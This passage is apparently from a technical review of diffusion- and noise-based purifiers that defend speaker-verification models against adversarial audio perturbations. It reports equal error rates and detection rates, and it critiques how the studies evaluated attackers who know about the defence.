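In 2025, Bai and colleagues proposed a purifier that blanks out random square patches of a recording's mel spectrogram and adds noise. A diffusion model then reconstructs the spectrogram with the help of an automatic transcript, and a vocoder turns the result into sound. The diffusion model trains only on ordinary speech, so it doesn't need examples of particular attacks.

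They applied it to ECAPA-TDNN with different shares of the spectrogram masked. The table gives the equal error rates in per cent. DAP is an earlier diffusion-based purifier, and DAC is a neural audio codec.

| Processing | Unaltered impostors | Perturbed impostors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 73.2 |
| Detector's model, no masking | 6.0 | 19.2 |
| Detector's model, 10% masked | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| Detector's model, 25% masked | 6.2 | 17.6 |
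| Detector's model, 50% masked | 18.8 | 27.6 |
| DAP | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| DAC | 33.0 | 35.0 |

With 10 per cent masked, purification removed most of the attack's effect but nearly tripled the error rate on unaltered recordings. Bai and colleagues describe the purified performance as close to normal, which is too generous for an error rate of 18.0 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent originally. The gap between the two columns also shows that some of the perturbation's effect remained.

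DAP and DAC left almost no gap, so they removed nearly all of the perturbation's effect, but they also removed much of what distinguishes speakers. The comparison may be unfair to the codec, which normally relies on large-scale pretraining but here was trained on the same small dataset as the new method.

The same system can reject suspicious recordings instead of cleaning them. It calculates the similarity score before and after purification, and raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than a threshold. Purification should change an ordinary recording's score only slightly but greatly reduce the score of an impostor's perturbed recording. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary recordings, the system detected 96.9 per cent of the perturbed ones, rising to 98.0 per cent when false alarms were allowed on 10 per cent.

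Those false-alarm rates would be a problem in everyday use. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Bai and colleagues used the same 1,000 perturbed recordings for every purifier, so they didn't test this system against an attacker who knew about it. An informed attacker would look for a perturbation that survives the reconstruction. This would defeat both the purifier and the detector, because the score would be high before and after processing. Joshi and colleagues had excluded uninformed attacks from their study because these make defences look better than they are.

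### Purifying with noise alone

Bai and colleagues' later study, from July 2026, starts from AudioPure, the diffusion purifier in the voice-cloning experiments. Its first stage mixes the recording $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the number of noising steps $t$ grows. Bai and colleagues compared the complete purifier with a version that stopped after adding the noise. Under a 50-step attack, the equal error rates were very similar. For verification, most of the protection therefore came from the noise, and the slow denoising mainly made the recording sound better.

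This is plausible because an attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact waveform. Random noise barely moves the embedding of ordinary speech, but it changes the waveform enough that the perturbation may no longer align with the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. Randomized smoothing relies on the same effect and averages the results over many noisy copies.

They then trained a network to choose part of the noise. It takes the recording and outputs a pattern $\tilde\varepsilon(x)$, which the method mixes with random noise:

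$$\varepsilon(x) = \lambda \frac{\tilde\varepsilon(x)}{\|\tilde\varepsilon(x)\|_2} + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,\epsilon.$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. During training, the method adds this noise to ordinary and perturbed recordings. The loss trains the noise network so that a fixed speaker encoder gives both an embedding close to that of the original recording. Unlike the mask diffusion detector, the method needs perturbed recordings for training.

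As printed, the formula gives the learned pattern a length of at most one, while random noise over three seconds of speech has a length of about 219 before weighting. The learned pattern can still have a comparable effect if it points in a direction to which the encoder is sensitive, because the random noise typically has a size of only about one in any single direction. The learned pattern pushes the embedding back by exploiting the same sensitivity that the attacker uses.

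The method needs about 0.014 seconds of computing per second of audio, so a three-second recording takes about 0.04 seconds. Adding a denoiser afterwards improves the sound.

Unlike the 2025 study, this one included attackers who knew about the purifier, as well as white-box and black-box attacks. Bai and colleagues report that the faster versions of their diffusion-style method matched or outperformed the best existing purifiers in these settings. An attacker who knows about the purifier can average the gradient over many draws of its random noise to find a perturbation that works for most of them, without having to predict the noise. The remaining protection therefore depends on how many draws and steps the attacker can compute.
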